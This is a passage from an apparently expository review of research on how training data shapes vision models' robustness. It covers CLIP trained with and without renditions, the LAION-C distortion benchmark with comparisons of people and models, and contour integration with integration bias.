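When Nguyen and colleagues replaced half of 15 million LAION images with Flickr images, the models fell between the LAION line and the Flickr line. Training on all 30 million images from both sources produced almost the same line. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's position to the other's. Adding training images can therefore lower effective robustness if they come from a source that is less useful for the test in question.

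The measure complicates these comparisons because it uses ImageNet accuracy as the baseline for every model. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on Flickr images. Each group tended to look more robust when the baseline test did not match its training data. The Flickr models looked more robust when ImageNet accuracy was used to predict ImageNet-V2 accuracy, and the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when accuracy on a test made of Flickr images was used instead.

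Shi and colleagues therefore used two baseline tests together, one for each training source, to predict accuracy on shifted test sets. Models trained on 15 million LAION images had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points when ImageNet was the only baseline and 0.00 when a LAION test was added. On ImageNet-R, their effective robustness fell from 9.48 to −0.65 points.

This changes how to interpret the models' advantage on renditions, but not how accurate they are. The LAION test contains images from the same source as the training set, so it probably includes some drawings. Models that do well on both this test and ImageNet-R may do so because they have already learned from drawings. Testing this requires removing the drawings from the training set.

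### Removing near-copies of the test images

The simplest explanation for CLIP's robustness is that it saw the test pictures during training. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have a near-duplicate in LAION, while 0.04% have one in ImageNet's training set. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) also reports that CLIP classified 69% of sketches correctly when LAION contained a duplicate, but only 35% when it contained nothing similar. Sketches with duplicates may be easier to classify, so the team retrained CLIP to measure the duplicates' effect directly.

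They first removed duplicates and near-duplicates within LAION, which left about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training photographs. They measured how similar two pictures were by comparing an existing CLIP model's internal representations of them. They then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to a test sketch than that sketch's closest match in ImageNet's training set.

| Images removed from the training set | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
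|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| 8.3 million close to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| 5.7 million close to ImageNet-R | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| 12.4 million close to any of six test sets | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing the training images most similar to the sketches lowered accuracy on the sketches by 5.4 points, but the model still scored about 31 points more than the ImageNet line predicts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches help but explain only a small part of CLIP's performance. They suggested that CLIP had learned more general features because LAION is large and varied.

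They also pointed out a gap in their test. If a test picture is a sketch of a dog, the method deletes similar sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of cats, chairs and trucks. CLIP could still learn from those how sketches depict fur, edges and shading, and combine this with what it has learned about dogs from photographs. To find out how well CLIP handles an unfamiliar style, researchers would have to remove every sketch, whatever its subject.

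### Sorting LAION by style

Much of the same group did this a year later in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They divided the 200 million LAION images into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases, mainly by texture. Pictures that preserved fine texture counted as natural, even if they had a watermark or a false background. Sketches, paintings, graphics and other pictures with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. Ambiguous pictures included collages, images of text, and tattoos on a clearly visible hand.

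One of the researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand. Two others relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority label matched the original label 93% of the time. The team trained several classifiers on these labels and chose one to pick out natural images and another to pick out renditions. Both were adapted from large CLIP models.

For this experiment, leaving out a good photograph matters less than letting in a drawing. The team therefore accepted an image only when the classifier was confident enough to be right 98% of the time on a validation set. At that setting, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions in the validation set. Applied to LAION, they produced two collections:

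- LAION-Natural, with about 57 million natural images
- LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million renditions

The remaining 64% of LAION went into neither group. With less strict settings, the classifiers labeled 61% of LAION as natural and 14% as renditions. Renditions make up between 0.4% and 1.2% of ImageNet, depending on which of the two settings is used.

The classifiers also showed that after the earlier experiment removed 12.4 million images close to the test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or about 12 million, were renditions. CLIP therefore still trained on many drawings and paintings in that experiment, even without the closest matches.

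The test sets also needed cleaning. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. The team ran the strict classifiers over every test set and kept only the images that clearly belonged, which cut ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to about 16,000.

### CLIP's accuracy without renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained the same small transformer, ViT-B/32, from scratch on several collections of 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned tests. The rendition average covers ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and five sets from DomainNet, which contains the same few hundred categories in several styles.

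| Training images | Renditions among them | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | Almost none | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Random sample of LAION | About 4.5 to 8 million | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images swapped for renditions | 13 million | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images swapped for renditions | 16 million | 38.58% | 42.07% |

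CLIP's accuracy on renditions was 17.81% when trained on LAION-Natural, which excludes them, and 39.58% when trained on the random web sample, a ratio of 0.45. The model trained on LAION-Natural did slightly better on natural images, so LAION-Natural was not simply a worse dataset.

On the original test sets, the same ratio is 21.98 ÷ 40.66, or 0.54. Cleaning the tests therefore changed the ratio noticeably, probably because the original rendition tests contain photographs that a model trained on photographs can recognise.

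The swap is the most direct evidence that content matters more than quantity. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions, while keeping the total number of images the same, more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. The random sample did almost as well with perhaps half as many renditions. Its many ambiguous images, some of which combine photographic and drawn elements, may have helped.

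The team repeated the comparison with smaller training sets of 16, 30 and 45 million images. At every size, the models trained on natural images were about 0.4 times as accurate as the web-trained models on most rendition tests, and about equally accurate on natural ones. The ratio on rendition tests hardly changed with size, though it should have risen if more photographs gradually made up for the missing drawings.

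Effective robustness followed the same pattern. On shifted tests made of photographs, all the CLIP models trained on parts of LAION had similar effective robustness. On sketches and renditions, the model trained on LAION-Natural had the lowest of these models, much closer to that of the ImageNet-trained networks. The team also trained ResNet-50 networks on a version of ImageNet filtered to keep only natural images. They were about as accurate as networks trained on unfiltered ImageNet, so ImageNet's few renditions had not been helping.

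This group's two studies are consistent if we distinguish copies of an image from images in the same style. *Comparative Vision Science*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' overview of its research, states that such models do more than retrieve similar examples but still need training images from the right domain. A CLIP model trained on many sketches can recognise new ones without having seen close matches, while one trained only on photographs recognises far fewer sketches.

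The definition of a natural image may help explain the result. Every picture in LAION-Natural preserves fine texture, so a network can use texture as a cue throughout training, as it can on ImageNet. Renditions remove or replace that texture, much as restyling did in Stylized-ImageNet. But the team did not measure shape bias, so it is unknown whether the renditions made CLIP rely more on shape.

### How many renditions to include

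The team also used the separate collections of natural images and renditions to vary the mixture while keeping the total number of images fixed. Combined accuracy on the two kinds of test was highest when renditions made up a quarter to a half of the training set. This range was similar for training sets of different sizes. Renditions make up about a fifth of LAION by the classifiers' estimates, slightly below the range.

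The best ratio depends on giving both kinds of test equal weight. A system that will be used only on photographs would gain little from training data that is half drawings. The supply of renditions also limited the experiment, capping an even mixture at 32 million images.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the natural images fixed and gradually added renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings and paintings, so photographs do help a network recognise renditions. However, a small number of renditions helped more than a much larger number of extra photographs. Adding renditions also slightly improved accuracy on photographs, but the benefit soon levelled off.

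### Other architectures, styles and sizes

All the CLIP models in the LAION-Natural study had the same small transformer design, so the results do not show whether a larger network would learn more about drawings from photographs. The researchers also did not check whether the classifiers used for the strict filtering favoured certain objects, and LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition probably differ in subject matter as well as style. Some of the benefit of adding renditions could therefore come from objects that were rare among the natural images, but this is unlikely to explain a twofold difference, because accuracy on photographs changed so little.

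Filtering errors probably have the opposite effect, raising the measured accuracy. If 2% of LAION-Natural is misclassified, it contains about a million images that are not clearly natural, and some may be drawings. A CLIP model that had never seen a rendition could therefore score below 17.81%.

The result is less certain to hold for the largest web-scale datasets. The team expects it to, because the ratio was so stable. But 57 million images is only about 3.6 times 16 million, whereas the largest version of LAION has 5 billion. Even if the ratio stayed constant, both kinds of model could become more accurate. A CLIP model trained on billions of photographs might recognise many more drawings than this one did, but still far fewer than a model whose training data included drawings.

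In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) used smaller training sets but tested more designs and distinguished styles more finely. They started with captioned photographs and added DomainNet pictures in chosen styles: clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and quickdraw (very simple drawings). They kept the total number of training images about the same. They then tested every model on sketches from the same group of categories, with all of DomainNet's categories as possible answers.

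| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and the four other styles | 30.1% |
| All styles, with sketches of other DomainNet categories | 28.1% |
| All styles, with sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| All styles, with sketches that include the tested categories | 44.3% |

The four other styles closed about 43% of the gap between the model trained on photographs and the one whose training included sketches of the tested categories. A network can learn something about an unseen style from related ones. This is consistent with the LAION-Natural result, because LAION-Natural excludes all of these styles. Some styles helped much more than others, and a few slightly lowered accuracy, so variety alone was not enough.

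Adding sketches of other DomainNet categories did not help, even though they included examples of the style. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a shortcut. If all the sketches in training show certain categories, the network may associate the sketch style with those categories and predict them for new sketches. When the team used sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, this shortcut was no longer useful, and accuracy rose to 36.9%.

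That condition resembles the near-copy experiment, which removed the sketches closest to the test images from CLIP's training data but kept many others. Kempf and colleagues propose that CLIP did well there by combining objects learned from photographs with a style learned from other sketches. They caution that other factors could have contributed.

The results were consistent across two transformer designs, a different training objective, and photograph collections of about 0.5 million to 10 million images. Ordinary classifiers trained with labels also did better when their training images included more styles, though CLIP was more accurate throughout. The dependence on varied styles is therefore not limited to one small transformer or to training with captions.

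Quickdraw was the exception. Even with every other style in its training set, CLIP correctly named 50.7% of quick drawings when it had seen drawings of the same categories, but only 1.7% when it had not. The team thought captions such as "a quickdraw of a dog" might have led the network to treat these drawings as a separate group. Removing the style from the captions brought the network's final representations of quick drawings closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on the unseen categories fell to 0.7%.

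Kempf and colleagues then traced which of the network's units contributed most to its answers for each category and style. Quick drawings shared fewer of these units with the other styles than those styles shared with one another. The network had apparently learned a partly separate way of recognising quick drawings, which worked for categories it had seen in that style but could not use what it had learned about other categories from photographs and paintings.

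## Testing web-trained models on distortions rare on the web

Mayilvahanan and colleagues made drawings unfamiliar to CLIP by taking them out of its training images. Doing the same for blur or noise would be much harder, because many web pictures are slightly blurred, grainy or compressed. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues instead left the training images unchanged and invented distortions that web pictures are unlikely to contain.

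### Why ImageNet-C no longer tests generalisation

ImageNet-C was a test of generalisation for networks trained on ImageNet because few of ImageNet's photographs are badly distorted. But when Li and colleagues searched LAION's 400 million images for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words, they easily found similar pictures for all four groups of corruptions. A high score on ImageNet-C therefore cannot show whether a web-trained model can cope with unexpected changes or has already learned from blurred and compressed pictures.

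Some web-trained models still do poorly on ImageNet-C, even though its distortions are familiar to them. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP averages only about 24.5% accuracy on ImageNet-C when it works from category descriptions alone. The models in Li's study were trained further on labelled ImageNet photographs and averaged near or above 60%. ImageNet-C can't be used to test how web-trained models handle distortions they have never seen.

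### Six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues narrowed a larger pool of distortions to six that were unlikely to occur on the web, hard for current models and varied in difficulty for people. Each distortion is applied at five strengths.

| Distortion | Change to the photograph | Weakest to strongest setting | What it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Pieces of other photographs, matched for colour, replace small tiles | Tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide | Edges and texture |
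| Glitched | Rectangular regions slide sideways and the colour channels separate | 4 to 20 regions | Global shape and texture |
| Vertical Lines | Short, bent lines in the average local colour replace the picture | 224 to 60 columns of lines | Contours and texture |
| Geometric Shapes | Squares, circles and stars cover the picture | 150 to 1,000 shapes, hiding 62% to 93% of the object | Outline, parts and colour |
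| Stickers | Small pieces of other photographs cover the picture | 100 to 1,200 pieces, hiding 66% to 92% of the object | Outline and parts |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Alternate squares of a grid become lighter and darker | Changes of 50 to as many as 255 brightness levels | Consistent light and dark |

Mosaic and Stickers remove useful details and add misleading ones, so a network that relies on small details may name what the added pieces show instead of the original object. Geometric Shapes tests whether a network can perceive a partly hidden object as a whole, an ability even infants have.

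The team applied every distortion to 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, 273 in each of 16 categories, to produce 131,040 pictures. Some categories, such as butterfly, snake and fruit, are new to this kind of experiment. The team tested 58 vision models on the pictures, and tested two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a sample of them.

Nineteen students each classified 600 pictures, half with one distortion and half with another, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, compared with 200 milliseconds in the earlier laboratory experiments, so a very short exposure would not explain a model outperforming them. They then had two seconds to click on a category, and they earned a small bonus for high accuracy.

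### How unfamiliar the distortions are

Li and colleagues treat a benchmark's difficulty as one sign that its distortions are unfamiliar to models. On versions of the two benchmarks with the same 16 categories, models' scores had levelled off on ImageNet-C but still varied widely on LAION-C.

This is weak evidence, because the team chose the distortions partly for their difficulty and set the highest strengths so that either people or a medium-sized transformer could only guess. A distortion can be hard because it is unfamiliar or because it destroys more of the picture.

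A later test in *Back to Source* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) helps to separate these explanations. It used a transformer trained only on ImageNet, to which both benchmarks' distortions should be unfamiliar. The model scored 49.8% on ImageNet-C at full strength but only 16.2% on LAION-C at medium strength, so LAION-C is much harder even for a model that was not web-trained.

Better evidence comes from a measure called the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares two collections of pictures. A network, here a CLIP model, first converts every picture into a list of numbers, its features. A program then calculates the average list for each collection (μ) and a table of how the numbers vary together (Σ, the covariance matrix):

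distance = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term grows as the averages move apart, and the second grows as the patterns of variation become less alike. The distance is 0 if both the averages and the patterns of variation match. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

Overall, LAION-C is less similar to LAION than ImageNet-C is, as measured with a CLIP model. LAION could still contain pictures like those in LAION-C, since a few thousand glitched images among 400 million would hardly change the averages. Glitch art and photo mosaics exist on the web, and the team based its Glitched distortion on a public program for making glitch art.

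The distance also depends on what the features record. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports that features from models of this kind reflect a picture's JPEG compression and camera model as well as its content. Some of the difference between 70 and 40 could therefore come from traces that have little to do with the visible distortion.

### Accuracy of people and models

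The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over the five strengths. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | EfficientNet-B3, trained only on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 40.2 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 31.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 37.6 |
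| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 12.2 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 45.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best people on unfamiliar distortions, whereas a few years earlier people were far ahead. Their evidence that models outperform people comes from Geometric Shapes, Stickers and Luminance Checkerboard, where the best model leads the best person by 18 to 41 percentage points.

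The results on the other three distortions are too close to call. Each person saw about 300 pictures with a given distortion, so an accuracy near 55% has a margin of error of almost six points. People did better than every model on Vertical Lines at full strength.

Comparing the best human scores with the best model scores also hides how much models vary. Only about six people saw each distortion, while the best model was selected from many. Nobody saw more than two distortions, so no one person achieved all six of the best human scores. Of the 16 vision models with full published results, seven beat the average person's overall score of 47.0%, two of them by less than a percentage point. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%.

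### ImageNet-trained and web-trained models

All the models in the next table ended their training on ImageNet. The second column shows the main set of images they learned from before that.

| Model | Earlier training images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs | Accuracy on LAION-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201 (convolutional) | None | 77.3% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | None | 81.2% | 19.9% |
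| EfficientNet-B3 (convolutional) | None | 82.3% | 33.2% |
| ViT-B, 16-pixel patches | 14 million, labelled | 85.5% | 47.1% |
| ViT-B, 32-pixel patches (CLIP) | 2 billion, captioned | 85.4% | 36.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B (CLIP) | 2 billion, captioned | 87.6% | 42.3% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL (CLIP) | 2 billion, captioned | 88.6% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L (CLIP) | 400 million, captioned | 88.3% | 57.8% |
| ViT-H (CLIP) | 2 billion, captioned | 88.6% | 57.3% |
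| EVA-02-L (transformer) | 38 million | 90.1% | 66.8% |
| EVA-G (transformer) | 30 million | 89.8% | 67.5% |

Web-trained models seem to have gained some robustness that goes beyond familiar distortions, because they keep much of their lead on new ones. ViT-L is 7 points ahead of ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and 38 points ahead on LAION-C. Models that do well on ImageNet-C also tend to do well on LAION-C. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the correlation between the two rankings implies that about 83% of pairs come in the same order on both tests.

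The number of web images explains little of this. Four of the CLIP models in the table learned from the same 2 billion captioned images, but their scores range from 36.4% to 57.3%, and the larger version of each design did better. A ViT-L trained on a fifth as many images did as well as the ViT-H. A ViT-B trained on 14 million labelled photographs beat the ViT-B trained on 2 billion web images by more than 10 points, though the one trained on photographs also divided pictures into smaller patches.

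The two EVA models did best, though they trained on only 30 million and 38 million images. They learned to predict a CLIP model's features for hidden parts of each picture, so web images influenced them indirectly. None of these comparisons varies only the training images. The ImageNet-only models with full results are mostly small convolutional networks, which may make web training look more important than it is.

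Li and colleagues suggest that training a model to fill in hidden patches may help it recognize covered objects. Results on Stickers support this. The large version of BEiT v2, another transformer trained this way, scored 43.8%, while the CLIP models scored no more than about 24%. But on Geometric Shapes, the same BEiT model scored only 11.8%, compared with 64.4% for ViT-H. Its ability to recognize objects under one kind of covering did not carry over to another, much as networks trained on one kind of noise in 2018 had failed on a similar kind.

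### Fine-tuning on the new distortions

Low scores could mean that the distortions leave too little to recognise. To check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H on about 336,000 ImageNet training pictures altered with the six distortions, then tested it on the benchmark.

| Test pictures | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
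| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Undistorted photographs | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Most of the pictures clearly contain enough information to identify the category. On Vertical Lines at full strength, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Mosaic remained difficult, and accuracy reached 47.7% at full strength. The paper's results for each strength of Stickers and Geometric Shapes do not match the averages above, so they can't show where those gains came from.

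This experiment measures what a network can learn from the distorted pictures, not how well it generalises, since the training and test distortions were the same. The network may also have learned cues that people can't use, as the information that lets it recognise a cat under Vertical Lines need not look like a cat to a person.

Adapting a model without labels helps much less. Yang and colleagues tested methods that adjust a model to unlabelled test pictures as they arrive. Their own method raised the ImageNet-trained transformer's accuracy on LAION-C from 16.2% to 26.3%. Tent, an earlier method, improved the same transformer's score on the older distortions in ImageNet-C from 49.8% to 58.1% but reduced its LAION-C score to 0.84%.

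### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

Li and colleagues report error consistency between models and people of 0 to 0.4 in their text and 0.15 to 0.45 in a figure caption. If a person and a model are each right on half of the pictures, a value of 0.4 means that they are both right or both wrong on 70% of them. Li and colleagues take these values to mean that recent models have become more accurate by using strategies unlike those of people.

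Some of GPT-4o's and Gemini's mistakes look unlike human ones. When they misclassified pictures with stickers, they typically named something on the stickers instead of the subject of the photograph behind them. Gemini called a ball drawn in vertical lines a bird and described its outstretched wings.

The error-consistency values are less conclusive than they seem. On Geometric Shapes, the average person scored 34.3% and the best model 81.0%. With accuracies that different, their error consistency across all distortion strengths combined could not exceed about 0.22, even if they relied on the same cues. The hardest pictures also add little information, since Xu and colleagues found that agreement drops sharply even between people once a distortion reduces them to guessing.

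The most important missing figure is how well people agree with one another on LAION-C, which can't be calculated because each person saw different pictures. Without it, 0.4 could be far below the human level or close to it. Klein and colleagues also point out that the study gives no confidence intervals, although its roughly 1,900 trials per distortion should make the values steadier than those from many earlier experiments. Li's conclusion is plausible mainly because the 2021 comparison showed that people agreed with one another more than with models on the older distortions.

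### Recognising the background instead of the object

Some models still choose the right category when stickers hide about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that these models use whatever background remains visible, such as water around a hidden boat. People can use the background too, but a model that uses it better is not necessarily better at recognising boats. Retesting the models with the backgrounds removed would show how much of their lead depends on the background.

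Another kind of test makes the suspicion more credible. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) began with simple descriptions such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model added details step by step, including a blurred pond behind the dragonfly and a porcelain teacup for it to sit on. An image generator produced each scene, and an object detector checked that the dragonfly was still there. Accuracy fell by about 45% for a group of models including CLIP, DINOv2 and EVA-02.

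The models evidently depend on objects appearing in ordinary surroundings, but the test does not isolate the effect of the background, because some changes added other objects or altered the main object's appearance. The program also kept the pictures on which a ResNet-50 performed worst, so the drop in performance is larger than it would be for randomly selected unusual scenes.

### Unfamiliar distortions and unfamiliar styles

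These results don't necessarily conflict with the LAION-Natural experiment, in which CLIP was less than half as accurate on renditions when its training images excluded them, because the two studies made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared models with people, who also struggle to see an object under a thousand geometric shapes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared CLIP trained without renditions to a version that had learned from them.

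The fine-tuning experiment allows a similar comparison for LAION-C. ViT-H averaged about 57% accuracy before training on the distortions and 88% afterwards. On Stickers, its accuracy before fine-tuning was 0.36 times its accuracy afterwards, slightly below the ratio of 0.45 for renditions. A model can therefore beat people on an unfamiliar distortion and still do far worse than it would after training on it.

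Unlike a sketch, a photograph under stickers or a checkerboard also retains pieces of real fur, metal or water, which appear many times in web training images. This fits the small gain from fine-tuning on Luminance Checkerboard, which keeps most of the photographic detail within each square, but it does not explain the large gain on Stickers.

Model size may also matter. The LAION-Natural experiment used a ViT-B with 32-pixel patches, the smallest CLIP transformer in the results above. Even when trained on 2 billion web images, a model of this design scored 36.4% on LAION-C, more than 10 points below the average person.

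## Recognising objects from broken outlines

Unlike most LAION-C pictures, a broken outline keeps none of an object's texture. A frying pan becomes a scatter of short marks, and an observer has to work out which marks belong to the same edge and join them. Vision scientists call this contour integration. People rely on it constantly, because branches, fences and furniture interrupt the outlines of objects behind them.

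*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 50 people and more than 1,000 networks recognise objects from broken outlines. The networks' training sets ranged from about 500 images to 5 billion. The paper concludes that networks can learn contour integration from enough data and do not need it built into their design.

### Line segments and dots

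The team started with 48 colour photographs of objects without backgrounds, four in each of 12 categories such as truck, banana, lamp and sewing machine. A filter measured the strength and direction of the edges at every point, and a program placed small marks along the edges. One version uses line segments that point along the edge. The other uses dots (phosphenes in the paper), which show where an edge is but not its direction.

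Each version has nine levels of fragmentation. The fullest has as many marks as fit along the contours without overlapping, and the sparsest has 12% of that number. The unbroken contour drawings and the original photographs bring the total to 20 conditions.

Half the people saw segments and half saw dots, and everyone also saw the drawings and photographs. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and the person then chose one of the 12 categories, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. People saw the sparsest pictures first and the fullest later, which could have let them learn the objects. But ten new people who saw only the drawings, the photographs and the fullest broken outlines did about as well, so practice probably made little difference.

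### Testing a network directly or with a new readout

The study used 528 networks that other groups had trained and 514 that the team trained itself. (These add up to 1,042, although the paper gives the total as 1,038.) The team trained its own networks on EcoSet, ImageNet and a larger version of ImageNet, and on subsets of these datasets with as few as 500 images. Gokce and Schrimpf are among the paper's authors, and the approach resembles that of their scaling study.

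In the direct test, each network classified the fragmented pictures using its usual ImageNet labels, which the team then converted to the 12 categories. Only 621 networks had suitable labels.

The other test kept the network's weights unchanged but replaced its final step with a simple linear classifier. For each condition, the team fitted this classifier to the responses in the layer before the network's output, using 120 ImageNet photographs, ten per category, broken into fragments in the same way. A network that fails the direct test but passes this one has extracted useful information from the fragments without connecting it to the right names. The classifier also gives networks an advantage over people, because it learns from labelled fragments of the tested categories, whereas people had only 24 practice trials with other objects.

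Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of marks. The table gives approximate accuracies from the lines that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to the results for people and for the networks trained by other groups.

| Marks shown | People | Networks tested directly | Networks with a new readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

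Doubling the number of marks raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points for people, 6 for networks with a new readout and 3 for networks tested directly. Most networks did about as well as people on the photographs and unbroken drawings, so the gap comes from breaking up the contours. The paper describes networks as barely above chance with 35% of the marks, even with a new readout, but their accuracy on its fitted line is about four times chance.

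In the direct test, GPT-4o came close to human accuracy, far ahead of every other model. It received the same instructions as people, with no new readout. OpenAI has not published details of GPT-4o's training images, so this result cannot show how much they contributed.

### Training-set size and accuracy

With new readouts, networks' accuracy had a correlation of 0.814 with the number of different images in their training sets, so training-set size statistically accounts for about two thirds of the variation in accuracy. The correlation with computation per image was only 0.334. Only networks trained on billions of images approached human performance. Averaged over all conditions, including the unbroken pictures, the best network with a new readout scored 55% and people scored 59%. Excluding GPT-4o, the best network in the direct test scored 36%.

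Like the earlier comparisons of existing models, this correlation does not isolate the effect of data. Models trained on billions of images also tend to train for longer and to learn from captions, and their web images include line drawings. Lonnqvist and colleagues accounted for each network's design family and computation per image, but not for these differences.

The team's own 514 networks avoid some of these problems, but their training sets stop at about 14 million images. As in Gokce and Schrimpf's study, a larger set also usually meant more showings. Many of the smallest training sets must have produced networks that could hardly recognise anything, and a network that cannot recognise a boot in a photograph will not recognise one drawn in dots. Such networks strengthen the overall correlation but give little information about the effect of increasing the training set from a million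 images to a billion. Lonnqvist and colleagues describe their main findings as observational.

They also report that architecture mattered less than data or computation. They measured this with the t-value, the size of an effect divided by its uncertainty. A design family with few networks can have a low t-value even if its design matters a great deal, so comparing scores directly is more convincing. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and transformers 31.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The best scores were also almost equal, at 55% for ConvNeXt, a convolutional design, and 54% for a transformer.

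### Integration bias

A network could recognise a fragmented object from the rough positions of the marks without joining them into contours. To separate the two, Lonnqvist and colleagues defined a measure they call integration bias:

integration bias = accuracy on segments − accuracy on dots

Integration bias is accuracy on segments minus accuracy on dots, so a network that scores 60% on segments and 50% on dots has a bias of 10 points. Both versions have the same number of marks, so an observer who does better with segments is probably using the segments' direction. Earlier research had shown that people detect a contour much more easily when its pieces line up. People had a large integration bias in this study, and networks had a smaller one on average.

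Integration bias had a correlation of 0.594 with training-set size and, in a subset of 50 networks, 0.671 with accuracy on ImageNet-C. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that networks learn contour integration from data and that this ability makes them more robust.

Both correlations could partly reflect general ability. A network that guesses on both versions has an integration bias of zero, so the bias can grow only once the network starts to recognise fragmented objects. Integration bias was just as strongly correlated (0.67) with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs in the same 50 networks. More accurate networks usually also do better on corrupted pictures, so the ImageNet-C result does not show that contour integration protects a network against noise or blur.

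Some evidence conflicts with this. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, a conference abstract about the same two kinds of stimulus, reports that some networks did better with segments than with dots, but that this advantage seemed unrelated to how well they recognised objects overall.

### Training on fragments

Lonnqvist and colleagues also trained several ResNet-18s, which are small convolutional networks, on ImageNet photographs alone or together with versions of the same photographs made of segments, dots or both. They used only the fullest level of fragmentation.

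Training on fragments improved accuracy on fragmented objects and gave the networks an integration bias. It also gave them a higher shape bias than a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, whose integration bias was barely half that of humans. However, it made the networks slightly less accurate on ordinary colour images.

To test whether the changes came only from line drawings looking very different from photographs, the team also trained networks on unbroken contours. This did not raise shape bias or integration bias as much, so having to link the pieces seems to matter more than the look of a drawing.

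The comparison has some limitations. The network trained only on photographs used a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, from the networks trained on fragments. Those networks were also trained on more than one version of each photograph, so they had more pictures to learn from. The paper describes its shape measure as both shape bias and accuracy on cue-conflict images, which are different measures.

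Even so, this is better evidence about training images than the correlation of 0.814, because the photographs and the network design stayed the same. Adding fragmented copies changed how the networks handled both broken outlines and cue-conflict images. However, this shows the effect of adding a particular kind of image, not of adding more ordinary ones.

### Data or architecture?

If contour integration comes from data, a standard network should acquire it with the right training. Kayyam (2026) argues instead in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that texture bias is part of the design of convolutional networks and that more data will not remove it. The networks' small windows favour local detail, and pooling, which merges neighbouring responses, discards the exact positions that define an object's overall shape. On this view, training on restyled or fragmented images changes a network's answers but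 not the underlying mechanism, so the network goes back to relying on texture when the pictures change.

Kayyam's experiment used pictures only 28 pixels wide. During training, squares always had stripes and circles always had dots, so a network could tell them apart by either shape or texture. The networks were nearly perfect on new pictures of the same kind. When Kayyam swapped the textures, accuracy collapsed because the networks relied on texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

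Kayyam's experiment shows which cue a network prefers when both work equally well. It does not test whether data could change that preference, because Kayyam did not vary the number or variety of training images. One of the networks, a multilayer perceptron, connects every pixel to every unit and has no sliding windows. It too did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so convolution cannot be the only cause of the preference. Hermann's experiment with large letters made of small ones also showed that convolutional networks can learn overall shape when their training requires it.

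The fragment-trained networks also pose a problem for Kayyam's argument. They were ordinary convolutional networks, and their shape bias rose on cue-conflict images, which look nothing like the fragments they were trained on.

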